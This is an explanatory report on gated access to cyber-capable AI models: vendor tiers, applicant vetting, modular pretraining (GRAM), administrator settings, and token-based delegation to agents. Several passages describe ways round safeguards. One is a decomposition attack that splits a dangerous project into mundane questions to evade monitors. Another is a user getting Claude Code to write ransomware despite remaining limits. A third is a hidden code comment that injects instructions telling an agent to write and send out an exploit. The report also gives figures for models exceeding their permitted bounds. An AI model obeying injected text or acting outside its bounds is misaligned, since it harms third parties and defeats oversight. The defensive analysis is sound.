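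The test measures a model's willingness to complete requests. A high score doesn't show that the model's code works or that the model would stay within the systems a tester has permission to attack. It also doesn't show that the model is safe, since a model that helped every criminal who asked would score 100%.

OpenAI's other tests suggest that the models differ more in how readily they comply than in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. But GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue, which refuses 98% of one set of attack requests, did best in the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most likely explanation is that refusals depend heavily on how a task is worded and set up, though OpenAI does not discuss the contrast.

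Offering a separate model protects less than it appears to. Ordinary users cannot select GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-5.6 Sol can do much of the same work and is restricted only by refusals and classifiers. Anyone who steals a Red customer's access can also use a model that rarely refuses requests.

Loosening a model's refusals can also make the model harder to control. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards add risks from misuse and from misalignment, where the model acts against its users' or developers' intentions. It published a more direct measure of misalignment with GPT-6 Cyber. When OpenAI left out the safety instructions it adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its permitted bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia. These are also OpenAI's own figures.

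### Checking permission when a request needs it

Both of these methods make the customer choose a level of access in advance. Shah and colleagues describe an alternative in which everyone uses the same capable model and the service checks permission only when someone tries to use a restricted ability. When a monitoring system detects, for example, an attempt to get help with a dangerous pathogen, a separate layer checks whether the user has passed review. If not, the service can end the conversation, instruct the model to refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model.

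Most people would never encounter the check, so the company could offer the capable model far more widely. Shah and colleagues also expect the check to withstand simple jailbreaks (prompts that cause a model to ignore its safety training), because such prompts don't change the user's entry in a database.

However, the check never runs on a request that the detector misses. In Wybitul's decomposition attack, a user tries to evade the detector by splitting a dangerous project into mundane questions. A detector could look for this pattern across a user's earlier conversations, but that would somewhat reduce the user's privacy. A more sensitive detector would catch more misuse but also interrupt more innocent people.

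One detection tool is the probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity while it works. Probes are fast and easy to retrain. A language model trained as a classifier can make finer distinctions but takes longer. Human reviewers are slowest, though perhaps harder to fool. Shah and colleagues recommend combining these tools, using a monitor that needs little computation to check all traffic and a more capable one to check doubtful cases. They noted in 2025 that the research they had found did not measure how much such combinations help.

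The same paper describes a cleaner separation, in which only reviewed users can reach the model with the dangerous ability, through its own secured connection. This is much like the separate models Wybitul considered. OpenAI's Cyber models look similar, but the general models offered alongside them can still write exploits.

### Building the capability into removable parts

Wybitul's proposal to give a model a removable module for each sensitive field was theoretical. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues have since built small models of this kind, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

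Roland and colleagues compare their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with data filtering, which they regard as the gold standard. A company that removes virology papers from the training data gets a model that never learned their contents, but it has to train a separate model for each kind of customer. GRAM is meant to produce the same set of models from a single training run.

#### How the modules work

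Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of parameters (adjustable numbers) called a multilayer perceptron. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds smaller blocks beside it, one for each restricted field. The layer then adds together the outputs of the blocks that are switched on:

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

Here *h*ᵢₙ is the numbers that enter the layer and *h*ₒᵤₜ the numbers that leave it. *E*ᵢ is one of the blocks, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that block is on and 0 if it is off. *E*₁ is the core, and *m*₁ is always 1. Suppose the other four blocks hold virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code, in that order. A member of the public would get the setting (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and an approved virologist (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Four switches allow 16 combinations, so in principle an issuer could match the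 model to each customer's credential.

The method works only if knowledge of viruses ends up in the virology block. In ordinary training, the computer measures the model's error on a batch of text and works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce it. These adjustments follow what mathematicians call the gradient. Every batch normally changes every parameter, which spreads each subject throughout the model. Gradient routing uses a label on the batch to decide which parameters may change:

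- For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology block both process the text. The virology block always changes afterwards. The core changes with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment.
- For a batch of general text, the core always changes. In one batch out of five, on average, the computer also switches on a randomly chosen extra block and lets it change. This trains the core to work whether or not other blocks are on.

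#### Measuring what a model has lost

Language models learn to predict text, and their loss is a measure of how badly they predict it. Loss is awkward to compare across subjects, because late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computing. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio, using an ordinary model trained on all the data as the baseline:

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ *L*⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

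*L* is a curve fitted to the baseline's loss on one subject during training. Its inverse, *L*⁻¹, gives the training step at which the baseline reached a given loss. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and the tested model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. An ideal system would score at least 1 on every subject a user may access and 0 on the rest.

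No real system has a ratio near 0, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its general knowledge of English. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its ability in virology.

In a first test on two million synthetic children's stories, four story topics stood in for restricted fields. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.77 on those it was meant to lose, while filtering scored 0.96 and 0.78. The gap between the two scores depends on how often restricted text is allowed to change the core. The score on removed topics was 0.69 when this was never allowed and 0.89 when it was always allowed, though always allowing it also improved performance on permitted topics.

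#### The experiments on dual-use subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, which is very small by commercial standards. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, scientific papers and computer code. They added 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private software. In total, the restricted material was 1% of the size of the general text.

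GRAM roughly matched filtering both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. So did another method, which trains the general model first and then adds a low-rank adapter (a compact set of extra parameters) for each subject. But the adapters generally interfered with one another when several were used at once, while switching on all four GRAM blocks did not reduce performance. GRAM would therefore be a better fit for a bank employee who needed both security knowledge and the bank's private code.

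GRAM also worked better when labels were missing, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet by subject. In a test with 400-million-parameter models and labels on only half the data, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects (lower is better), while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. Filtering has to treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology block seems to absorb much of the knowledge in such papers once it has begun to specialize, but Roland and colleagues present this as a hypothesis.

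They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. As the models grew, filtering removed virtually no general ability and left a wider gap on the excluded subjects, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. A plausible reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more field-specific knowledge. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it kept, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

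The fivefold saving comes from counting training runs. The main experiment compared five versions of the model, one with no restricted subject and one for each of the four restricted subjects. Filtering required a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five with about the computation of one run. The saving is only relative to filtering, so a company that now trains one model and puts classifiers around it would save nothing on training. It would also have to store four extra blocks, about 200 million parameters in the 800-million-parameter version.

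#### How hard the removal is to undo

To test whether the models had lost their knowledge of a subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples of it and measured how much knowledge returned. MaxEnt, a method for removing knowledge after training, failed this test because most of what it had suppressed came back. GRAM resisted this recovery about as well as filtering did.

The fine-tuning used only 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens. That was 1.3% of the 800-million-parameter model's earlier training data on each subject. The amount was the same for every model size, so the share fell to about 0.2% at 5 billion parameters. Part of the apparent gain in resistance with size must come from this shrinking share. Roland and colleagues say the test represents an attacker with limited means, and that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover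 part of a subject even from a filtered model.

This weakness matters less when the company keeps the model on its own computers and doesn't offer fine-tuning. It would matter a great deal if someone stole the parameters, or if the company published a version with the sensitive blocks removed, as the paper suggests it might. GRAM also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a virologist's credential, because the service would switch the virology block on for them.

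The method looks better suited to biology than to computer security. The cybersecurity material consisted of academic papers, while billions of tokens of ordinary code went into the core, and finding a flaw depends heavily on skill at reading code. Roland and colleagues accept that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap this much. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, so it is unknown whether a model without its cybersecurity block would be worse at writing an exploit.

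The researchers have not tried GRAM at the scale of leading models or in a commercial service, and they don't know how it would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two of them work at Anthropic, which helped supply computing for the scaling experiments, but there is no public sign that any deployed model uses GRAM. Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program adjusts safeguards, and OpenAI attributes its Cyber models' behaviour to additional training.

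## Certification: what applicants must prove

An issuer deciding who qualifies for a restricted function can check four separate things: who the applicant is, whether they have the skill for the work, whether the owner of a given system has agreed to a test, and whether the applicant will keep the access secure. Proving one of these does little to prove the others. A passport doesn't show that its holder can test a network, and an excellent tester may still leave a laptop unlocked.

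The table lists what Anthropic asks of a company's in-house attack team when it applies for Red Team Access. The last column shows whether an outsider confirms each item or the applicant only states it.

| What the issuer wants to know | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie from the person applying; the company's legal name, address and registration number | Persona, an outside verification firm |
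| Competence | Team members' certificates, published work, or a redacted report of an internal test | Certificate issuers and publishers, or the team itself |
| Authorization to test a system | Confirmation that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance | The applicant |
| Secure handling of the access | Proof of a security programme; statements about logins, devices, network controls and background checks | Often an auditor for the programme, the applicant for the rest |

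A valid passport, a testing certificate and well-managed laptops don't prove good intent, because a criminal can have all three. The closest thing to evidence of intent is the applicant's own description of the work, and an approval can depend heavily on it. In an email of 2 September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic told one applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".

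Of the four things applicants must prove, identity is tested most thoroughly. Persona compares the applicant's selfie with the photo on the ID and checks that a live person is in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges are not accepted. The check ties a legal name and a face to an account, but it does not show where the person works. It also covers only the applicant. Colleagues who will share an organization's access don't apply separately, so Anthropic relies on their employer to know who they are.

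Of the things applicants must prove, authorization has the weakest evidence. A bank's confirmation covers every test its staff will ever run, and Anthropic sees no signed permission before it answers a particular request. Small testing firms may send a redacted statement of work from a past job, which shows that a client once hired them but not that the owner of the next target has agreed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

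An applicant for Defense Access completes the identity check, describes its security work, accepts the terms, and attests to two basic controls on logins and API keys. An organization also provides its business details. An independent researcher can qualify with little more than an ID and a description of the work.

For Red Team Access, the documents depend on what kind of organization is applying:

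| Applicant | What it must show |
|---|---|
| In-house team | A security programme; the team's name, lead and approximate size; advance authorization for every test; and certificates, public work or a redacted test report |
| Testing firm | Any one of: a listing as a body that assigns numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams; a recent credit for finding a flaw; or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
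| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two certified testers; and a redacted work document or client reference from the past 12 months |
| Government team | The same as an in-house team, without proof of a security programme |

An in-house team can prove its security programme with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period. Alternatively, it can submit the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report or show that it has run a paid bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) for at least a year.

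The requirements for established testing firms look oddly light by comparison, given that these firms attack other people's systems. This may be partly because accreditation bodies and FIRST do their own vetting. A CVE credit, by contrast, is evidence that a firm found a flaw, but not of how it supervises its staff. The credit does give new firms a way to qualify, since a company founded six months ago cannot meet the one-year rule. A firm that matches a row may still be turned down.

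An ordinary approval covers only internal work, so a testing firm needs a second one before it uses Claude for clients. The firm must explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off on the arrangement. Anthropic may remove a firm from the program for serving customers without this approval.

Specialized Access requires Anthropic's most demanding review, which it conducts with the US government for every organization. The applicant must show that it is allowed to test the relevant kind of critical system and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. The tier's first holders were exempt. They were members of Project Glasswing, whom Anthropic had picked by hand some months earlier, and they moved into the tier without a new review for the models current at the time.

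Anthropic asks applicants for links that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For security controls, it mostly relies on the applicant's own statement. A Red Team applicant, for example, attests that its testers work on devices the organization controls and that it carries out background checks. The main exception is the handling of API keys, which the Console enforces by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's rules.

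### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI has separate routes for individuals and organizations. An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and secure the account with a physical key before starting the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, that check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. An individual who passes can qualify only for Daybreak Blue.

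Any employee can start an organization's application, and an administrator submits it. Persona then emails the contact named on the form to verify the business, and OpenAI does its own checks of eligibility and suitability. An organization may receive Blue, Red or both. Red customers must also require staff to use single sign-on, where one company login controls access to many services.

OpenAI describes its criteria only in general terms. It considers identity, risk, intended use, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion concerns the applicant's value to others rather than the danger it poses, so two equally trustworthy firms could get different decisions. Anthropic's lists let a firm judge its chances before applying. OpenAI's approach leaves more room for a good applicant with unusual evidence but gives it little idea what to send.

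OpenAI relies more openly on contract. Under the participant addendum in use in August 2026, the customer warrants that everything on its application is true and must report any material change for as long as it uses the access. Giving false information or failing to report a change is a material breach. The signer separately attests that they have checked the answers carefully and have authority to sign for the company.

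The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts and keys. If someone uses them in breach of the addendum and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a term are exempt.

These promises give a bank a strong reason to answer carefully and supervise its testers, since it has money and a reputation to lose. They do much less to deter a front company with no money. Stopping one depends mostly on the identity and business checks, though a patient criminal can register a real company to pass them.

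### Which tiers the bank needs

The fictional bank's teams would fit the two schemes as follows:

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Interbank group | Red Team Access, then Specialized Access for work that remains blocked | Daybreak Red |
| Account administrators | No tier, but one of them submits the application | No tier, but one of them submits the application |
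| All other staff | None | None |

For its penetration testers, the bank would send Anthropic:

- its legal name, address and registration number, with photo ID from the administrator who applies;
- a description of what the testers do and how they will use Claude;
- proof of its security programme, such as its SOC 2 report;
- the team's name, its lead and its size of about 70;
- confirmation that someone in authority approves each test beforehand;
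- certificates held by some of the testers, or a redacted report;
- its listing in the banking sector's registry, if it counts as an operator of critical infrastructure;
- attestations about logins, keys, company accounts, devices, network controls and background checks.

The interbank group has a harder case to make. It would have to name the tests that Red Team Access blocks and show that it is authorized to carry them out. The bank can authorize attacks on its own payment servers, but it would need the operator's permission to attack a network that belongs to a central bank or a shared payments company. Anthropic would also want attestations that the group uses single sign-on and company-managed devices protected against malware.

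The bank's staff can start work before all of this is finished, because an organization that applies for a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. To apply to OpenAI, the bank would complete one application and Persona's business check, and state that it wants Red, which OpenAI approves separately from Blue. The interbank group would need a further approval only if it wanted GPT-6 Cyber.

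### How many malicious applicants get through

An invented example shows what even good vetting leaves behind. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and, by mistake, 5% of the other 9,900. In general, with *N* applicants, a malicious share *p*, a catch rate *c* and a false rejection rate *r*:

malicious holders = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

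legitimate holders = *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

In this example, 10 malicious applicants and 9,405 legitimate ones receive credentials. The issuer also rejects 585 applicants, of whom 495 (85%) are legitimate. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that an applicant is malicious, even though the vetting is fairly accurate.

The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change from the first case | Malicious holders | Legitimate holders | Legitimate applicants rejected |
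|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Vetting catches 99% of malicious applicants | 1 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Vetting catches 50% of malicious applicants | 50 | 9,405 | 495 |
| 5% of applicants are malicious | 50 | 9,025 | 475 |
| Vetting wrongly rejects 20% of the others | 10 | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Vetting wrongly rejects 1% of the others | 10 | 9,801 | 99 |

Safety depends mostly on how many malicious people apply and what fraction of them get certified. If 100 malicious people apply, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% cuts the number certified from ten to one. Making certification harder for honest applicants lowers that number only if the same rule also catches malicious ones.

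In practice, the catch rate and the false rejection rate tend to rise together. Suppose an issuer demanded more documents, which raised the catch rate to 95% and the false rejection rate to 20%. It would keep out five more malicious applicants and turn away 1,485 more honest ones, or about 300 for each additional malicious applicant stopped. That might be reasonable for a tier that covers attacks on power grids, but it would be hard to defend for one whose holders mostly analyse malware.

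Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If everyone tried up to three times and each review were independent, with the original rates, vetting would admit about 27 malicious applicants and wrongly exclude only one honest person. But real reviews are not independent. An honest researcher without a certificate will probably fail each time for the same reason, while a forger can learn from a refusal and fix the document. An issuer can recover some of the protection lost to repeat attempts by comparing each new application with the old one.

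Legitimate accounts can also be stolen. If thieves took over one in 500 of them, they would have about 19, nearly twice as many as the ten malicious holders that vetting had let through. Beyond some point, an issuer gains more by protecting approved accounts than by examining applicants more closely. That point is hard to determine, because an issuer seldom learns that someone it approved was malicious until harm has occurred, and it may never learn whether someone it rejected was malicious.

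### Waiting times and refusals

Anthropic's reviews have become slower as its tiers have become more demanding. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days for every applicant. In early October, the target was seven business days. By the start of December, it was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and Specialized Access had no target. Anthropic warned that high demand was delaying Red Team reviews. OpenAI's guidance for Daybreak applicants gives no target.

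Some early applicants got approval within days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports getting approval within a few days in April. Both accounts come from approved applicants, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical applicant waited.

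Fast approval leaves the reviewer little time, and Helton thought the process "wasn't exactly robust". After his approval, he got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write ransomware, which the company had told him would remain off limits. This was more a failure of the safeguards than of the vetting, because Helton writes as someone familiar with authorized attack work and Anthropic was probably right to approve him. But the remaining limits would not have stopped a criminal who had talked his way in either.

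Anthropic also said in July that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered an appeal form. Some of its grounds for refusal have nothing to do with an applicant's honesty. In October, these included the risk that a government could compel an organization to hand over its access, and serving mainly military, intelligence or police customers. A reputable firm cannot overcome either ground with better paperwork, and would have to find different customers to overcome the second.

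OpenAI excludes whole regions from Daybreak. It tells people whose accounts fall outside its coverage that it cannot approve them, but that they can keep using ChatGPT. When an individual fails verification, support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy is defensible because a detailed explanation would help a forger on the next attempt, but it leaves an honest applicant unsure whether the problem was a blurred photo, a mismatched name or something more serious.

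Refusal also has a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that a security company's competitive advantage used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. A small testing firm that waits two months for approval may lose work to a rival that already has it.

### OpenAI's verification fault

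On 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks as individuals found that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. They complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. Some had held access for a day and others for more than a month. Several said they got no warning and that the website invited them to start verification as if for the first time.

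In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. One user wrote that support had confirmed the issue caused their loss of access and told them to reapply, but the system then found them ineligible. Support said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Others said they had failed verification three times and could no longer start a check.

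OpenAI later called the fault "our error" on its help page. It said it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, whose owners could reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of success. The page doesn't make clear what went wrong. The fault may have damaged sound approvals, in which case OpenAI took access from people who had earned it. Or the system may have approved people without checking them properly, in which case removing their access was sensible and some of the later refusals were correct. The second explanation better fits OpenAI's insistence on new applications, but the company has not confirmed it.

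The thread cannot show how many people lost access, since those who got it back easily had less reason to post. It is better evidence that users lacked a remedy. Even a user whose loss OpenAI attributed to its own mistake had to repeat the automated check, and found nobody in support who could override the result. OpenAI's account mentions only individuals. Organizations go through a separate process with more human contact.

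### The comparison with banks

Banks have vetted customers for decades, and Helton compares the new schemes to the "know your customer" rules that US banks follow. He describes three parts:

- A bank establishes a customer's real identity before it opens an account. The photo ID and business checks at OpenAI and Anthropic are close equivalents.
- The bank works out what normal activity looks like for that customer, so that unusual activity stands out.
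- It examines high-risk customers more closely and keeps watching them. The higher tiers of AI access follow the same idea.

Helton sees the second part in Anthropic's safeguards, which block suspicious commands, but the resemblance is loose. As Anthropic described them in July, the safeguards respond to kinds of activity, such as writing ransomware, whoever the customer is. A bank looks for activity that is unusual for the particular customer, such as a sudden deposit of a million dollars by a small bakery that normally takes in a few thousand a week. An AI company doing the same would notice if a team that said it reviewed code for a hospital began asking for attacks on routers in another country. The company could compare such requests with the description of work on each application.

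The banks' record suggests that initial checks achieve little without this later comparison. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to money-laundering offences. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with help from bank employees. The law had required TD Bank to identify its customers throughout. Its larger failure was in monitoring, because for six years its automated system did not cover most of its transactions by value. One case cannot show how well the rules work overall, and nobody can count the criminals whom ID checks deterred from opening accounts.

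US law also makes banks liable for what customers do with the money, a pressure AI companies so far do not face. Helton noted that "willful blindness" was no defence. He could not tell whether Anthropic had begun vetting to prevent harm or to protect itself in a future lawsuit, and expected the first such case to show whether the checks would help the company in court.

The comparison with banks is least reassuring on timing, because late discovery is worse for an AI company than for a bank. A bank that discovers laundering late can sometimes freeze the money still in the account, but an AI company cannot recall an exploit that its model has already written.

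## How administrators pass access on to developers

Once OpenAI or Anthropic has approved the fictional bank, an administrator there decides which staff and projects get the restricted functions. For most of the 70 testers, that decision is the only check on them as individuals. The rules below applied at the start of December 2026.

### Assigning access at Anthropic

On the Claude Console, access attaches to a workspace. Only the organization's admins or owners can see or change it, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The administrator:

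1. creates a workspace for the security work, or picks an existing one other than the default workspace;
2. adds the people who should have the access, and nobody else;
3. opens the page for the approved tier and turns on the switch beside that workspace;
4. corrects any setting that the page marks as failing the tier's requirements.

The default workspace is probably excluded because it has no member list of its own. Anthropic grants access to it based on people's roles in the whole organization, so an administrator could not limit it to the testers. The workspace that Anthropic creates automatically for Claude Code would also be a poor choice, because every employee who signs in to that tool with a Console account joins the workspace.

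Anthropic also has a role called Workspace Admin, which gives someone control of a single workspace's settings and members. A Workspace Admin who is an ordinary developer elsewhere can't turn on Red Team Access, but could apparently give a colleague access by adding them to a workspace where it is already on. The bank should therefore be as careful about who gets this role as about who can turn on Red Team Access.

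Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's subscription for large organizations, uses roles instead of workspaces. An Owner creates a custom role, assigns it to groups of staff, and adds the approved tier to it. Users must also have accounts of the "Custom" type, because Anthropic does not extend the access to built-in roles such as Owner. An Owner can therefore give testers the access without automatically receiving it, which is closer to what the bank wanted.

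As on OpenAI's platform, a person's roles add up, according to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*. The organization's own settings can still impose a ceiling. Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization* describes how this works for models. If *O* is the set of models the organization has enabled, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sets that a person's two roles allow, then:

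models available = *O* ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂)

If the bank has disabled Mythos for everyone, a role that includes it does not give anyone access. If the bank enables Mythos, a person can use it as long as at least one of their roles includes it. An administrator who added Red Team Access to a role shared by all staff could not remove branch managers' access by giving them a second, stricter role. The "View effective role" option helps to catch such mistakes by listing what a person can do and which role allows it.

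### Assigning access at OpenAI

OpenAI separates API access from access through ChatGPT and Codex. One approval covers both, but the bank has to turn each on separately.

For the API, an organization owner enables the approved tier in a project's settings. Someone who owns only the project cannot do this, but they can add members, who can then create keys, so the bank has to monitor project owners too. The default project is a poor place for restricted work because it inherits the organization's full configuration and no one can add members to it directly.

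For ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner first turns off both tiers in the default settings, then turns on Blue or Red for a particular role. Leaving Red on by default could give access to people who have nothing to do with testing. OpenAI's troubleshooting page refers to an "admin" making the change, while its onboarding guide refers to an owner. Because OpenAI lists custom roles among the things owners manage, the bank should expect to need an owner.

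### Counting the bank's seats

Anthropic counts every Console administrator towards the 75-person limit on Red Team Access, even those who never test anything. They have an automatic place in every workspace, which the bank cannot take away without first changing their role in the organization. If *T* is the number of testers, *A* the number of administrators and *B* the number of people who are both, then:

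seats = *T* + *A* − *B*

The bank has 70 testers and six administrators who do no testing. That total of 76 is one over the limit, so every workspace loses its special access until the number falls, and all 70 testers go back to the ordinary safeguards.

The bank could remove a tester, but testers need the access and administrators don't. It could instead give some of the administrator roles to testers. That would reduce the count if the Console counts each person once, but those testers could then give access to colleagues.

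It is better to have fewer administrators. Demoting one brings the count down to the limit of 75, but the bank would exceed it again as soon as it promoted someone to cover a holiday. Demoting three leaves two seats free. Those three lose automatic access to all workspaces and keep only their individually assigned memberships.

Suppose 12 of the 70 testers form the interbank group, and Anthropic has approved them for Specialized Access. A compliant arrangement would be:

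| Workspace | Tier | People | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Red Team Access | 70 testers and 3 administrators | 73 of 75 |
| Interbank testing | Specialized Access | 12 of those testers and 3 administrators | 15 of 25 |
| Customer chatbot | None | The chatbot's developers and 3 administrators | No cap |

The table assumes that Anthropic counts seats separately for each tier. It also follows Anthropic's advice to keep each tier in its own workspace, so that the interbank group uses the most permissive safeguards only for work that needs them.

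The bank can fill a free seat without applying again, but only with someone from the team it named in its application. It can't give the seat to an outside contractor, because Anthropic expects the contractor's firm to submit its own application. OpenAI's onboarding guide mentions no fixed number of seats, but it tells customers to confirm the approved users with OpenAI before setting up access.

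### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The three remaining administrators can still use functions they don't need. That breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should have only the access its work requires. API keys can also give more access than needed. A new key that belongs to an OpenAI user has full permissions unless its creator restricts it. A service account's key can read and change everything the API offers in its project, and the owner can restrict the key only after creating it.

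Separation of duties is the related principle that no one person should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. In a bank, one clerk might prepare a large payment and another release it. Likewise, testers should not approve their own access to AI functions. OpenAI separates some administrative work this way, so a global admin, who manages logins across a company's accounts, does not automatically become an owner or admin of every workspace and API organization.

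A program can cause harm even when every user's permissions are set correctly. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, named this problem the "confused deputy" in 1988, after an incident with a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run). The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

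The bank could build an assistant for all its staff and run it with a key from its Daybreak Red project. If a branch manager then asked the assistant for an exploit, OpenAI would receive a request with a valid key, an approved model and the correct access setting, so it would handle the request with reduced refusals. The assistant would be a confused deputy, because it would be using its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

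Hardy's remedy was to make the user supply the permission along with the name of the file. The compiler would then write the debugging information with the user's permission instead of its own, and the attempt to write to the billing file would fail. The bank's assistant could likewise check what the person asking is allowed to do before it uses the Red project, so a branch manager would get the ordinary safeguards.

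### An AI agent with a developer's access

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, reading files and running commands with little supervision. If a tester starts one with their own login or key, the agent can do much of what the tester can, and it acts on the tester's behalf while reading a lot of text written by strangers.

Suppose the tester asks an agent to review code from an outside supplier, and an attacker has hidden a comment in it that tells the agent to write an exploit for another company's website and send it to an unfamiliar address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read. If the agent obeys, it uses the tester's credential to do the work of an attacker who has none.

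Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, would limit the damage. An agent that only reviews code doesn't need the setting for writing exploits or permission to send data to unfamiliar addresses. Separation of duties would require a person to review the agent's work before it takes effect. OpenAI tells customers to name who will run their first Daybreak workflow and who will review it.

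NIST has begun to study the wider problem. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify and authorize agents, how to keep records that prevent anyone from later denying an action, and how to limit prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST issued the paper as a draft to gather views on what guidance should cover, so the bank cannot yet treat it as a set of rules.

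One of those responses came from Pindrop, which sells voice authentication. It argued that everything an agent does on someone's behalf depends on the moment when that person authorizes it. Pindrop has a commercial interest in stronger checks at that moment, but the argument is sound, because even careful limits on an agent achieve little if an impostor authorized it.

### A token that can only lose power

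Ideally, the tester could give the agent part of their access, and the agent could reduce it further but never increase it. The capability lists that Dennis and Van Horn designed in 1966 had this property, because a program could pass on only access that it held. Macaroons, which researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2014, provide the same property with a token that a program can send over a network.

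Companies don't normally let the holder of an API key make a more limited copy of it, so the bank would need its own gateway, a program that keeps the real OpenAI key and forwards requests. The gateway makes tokens from a secret number, *K*, using HMAC, a standard calculation that combines a secret with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the secret can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the code.

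The gateway starts a token for tester 41 and limits it to one project:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "tester 41")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "project = payments-test")

The tester receives the text of both messages and the code *s*₁. Before starting an agent to review code, the tester adds two more conditions without having to contact the gateway:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "access = daybreak_blue")

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "expires at 17:00 today")

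The agent receives the four messages and *s*₃, but none of the earlier codes. When it makes a request, the gateway starts from *K*, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with *s*₃. If the two match, nobody has changed or removed a condition. The gateway then checks that the request meets every condition. If the hidden comment leads the agent to ask for `daybreak_red`, the gateway refuses.

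To get rid of the Blue condition, the agent would need *s*₁, which the tester kept. It can still add a condition, such as a limit to one folder, before handing part of the work to another agent. Each step can only remove permissions:

new permissions = old permissions ∩ whatever the new condition allows

This is the opposite of how roles combine.

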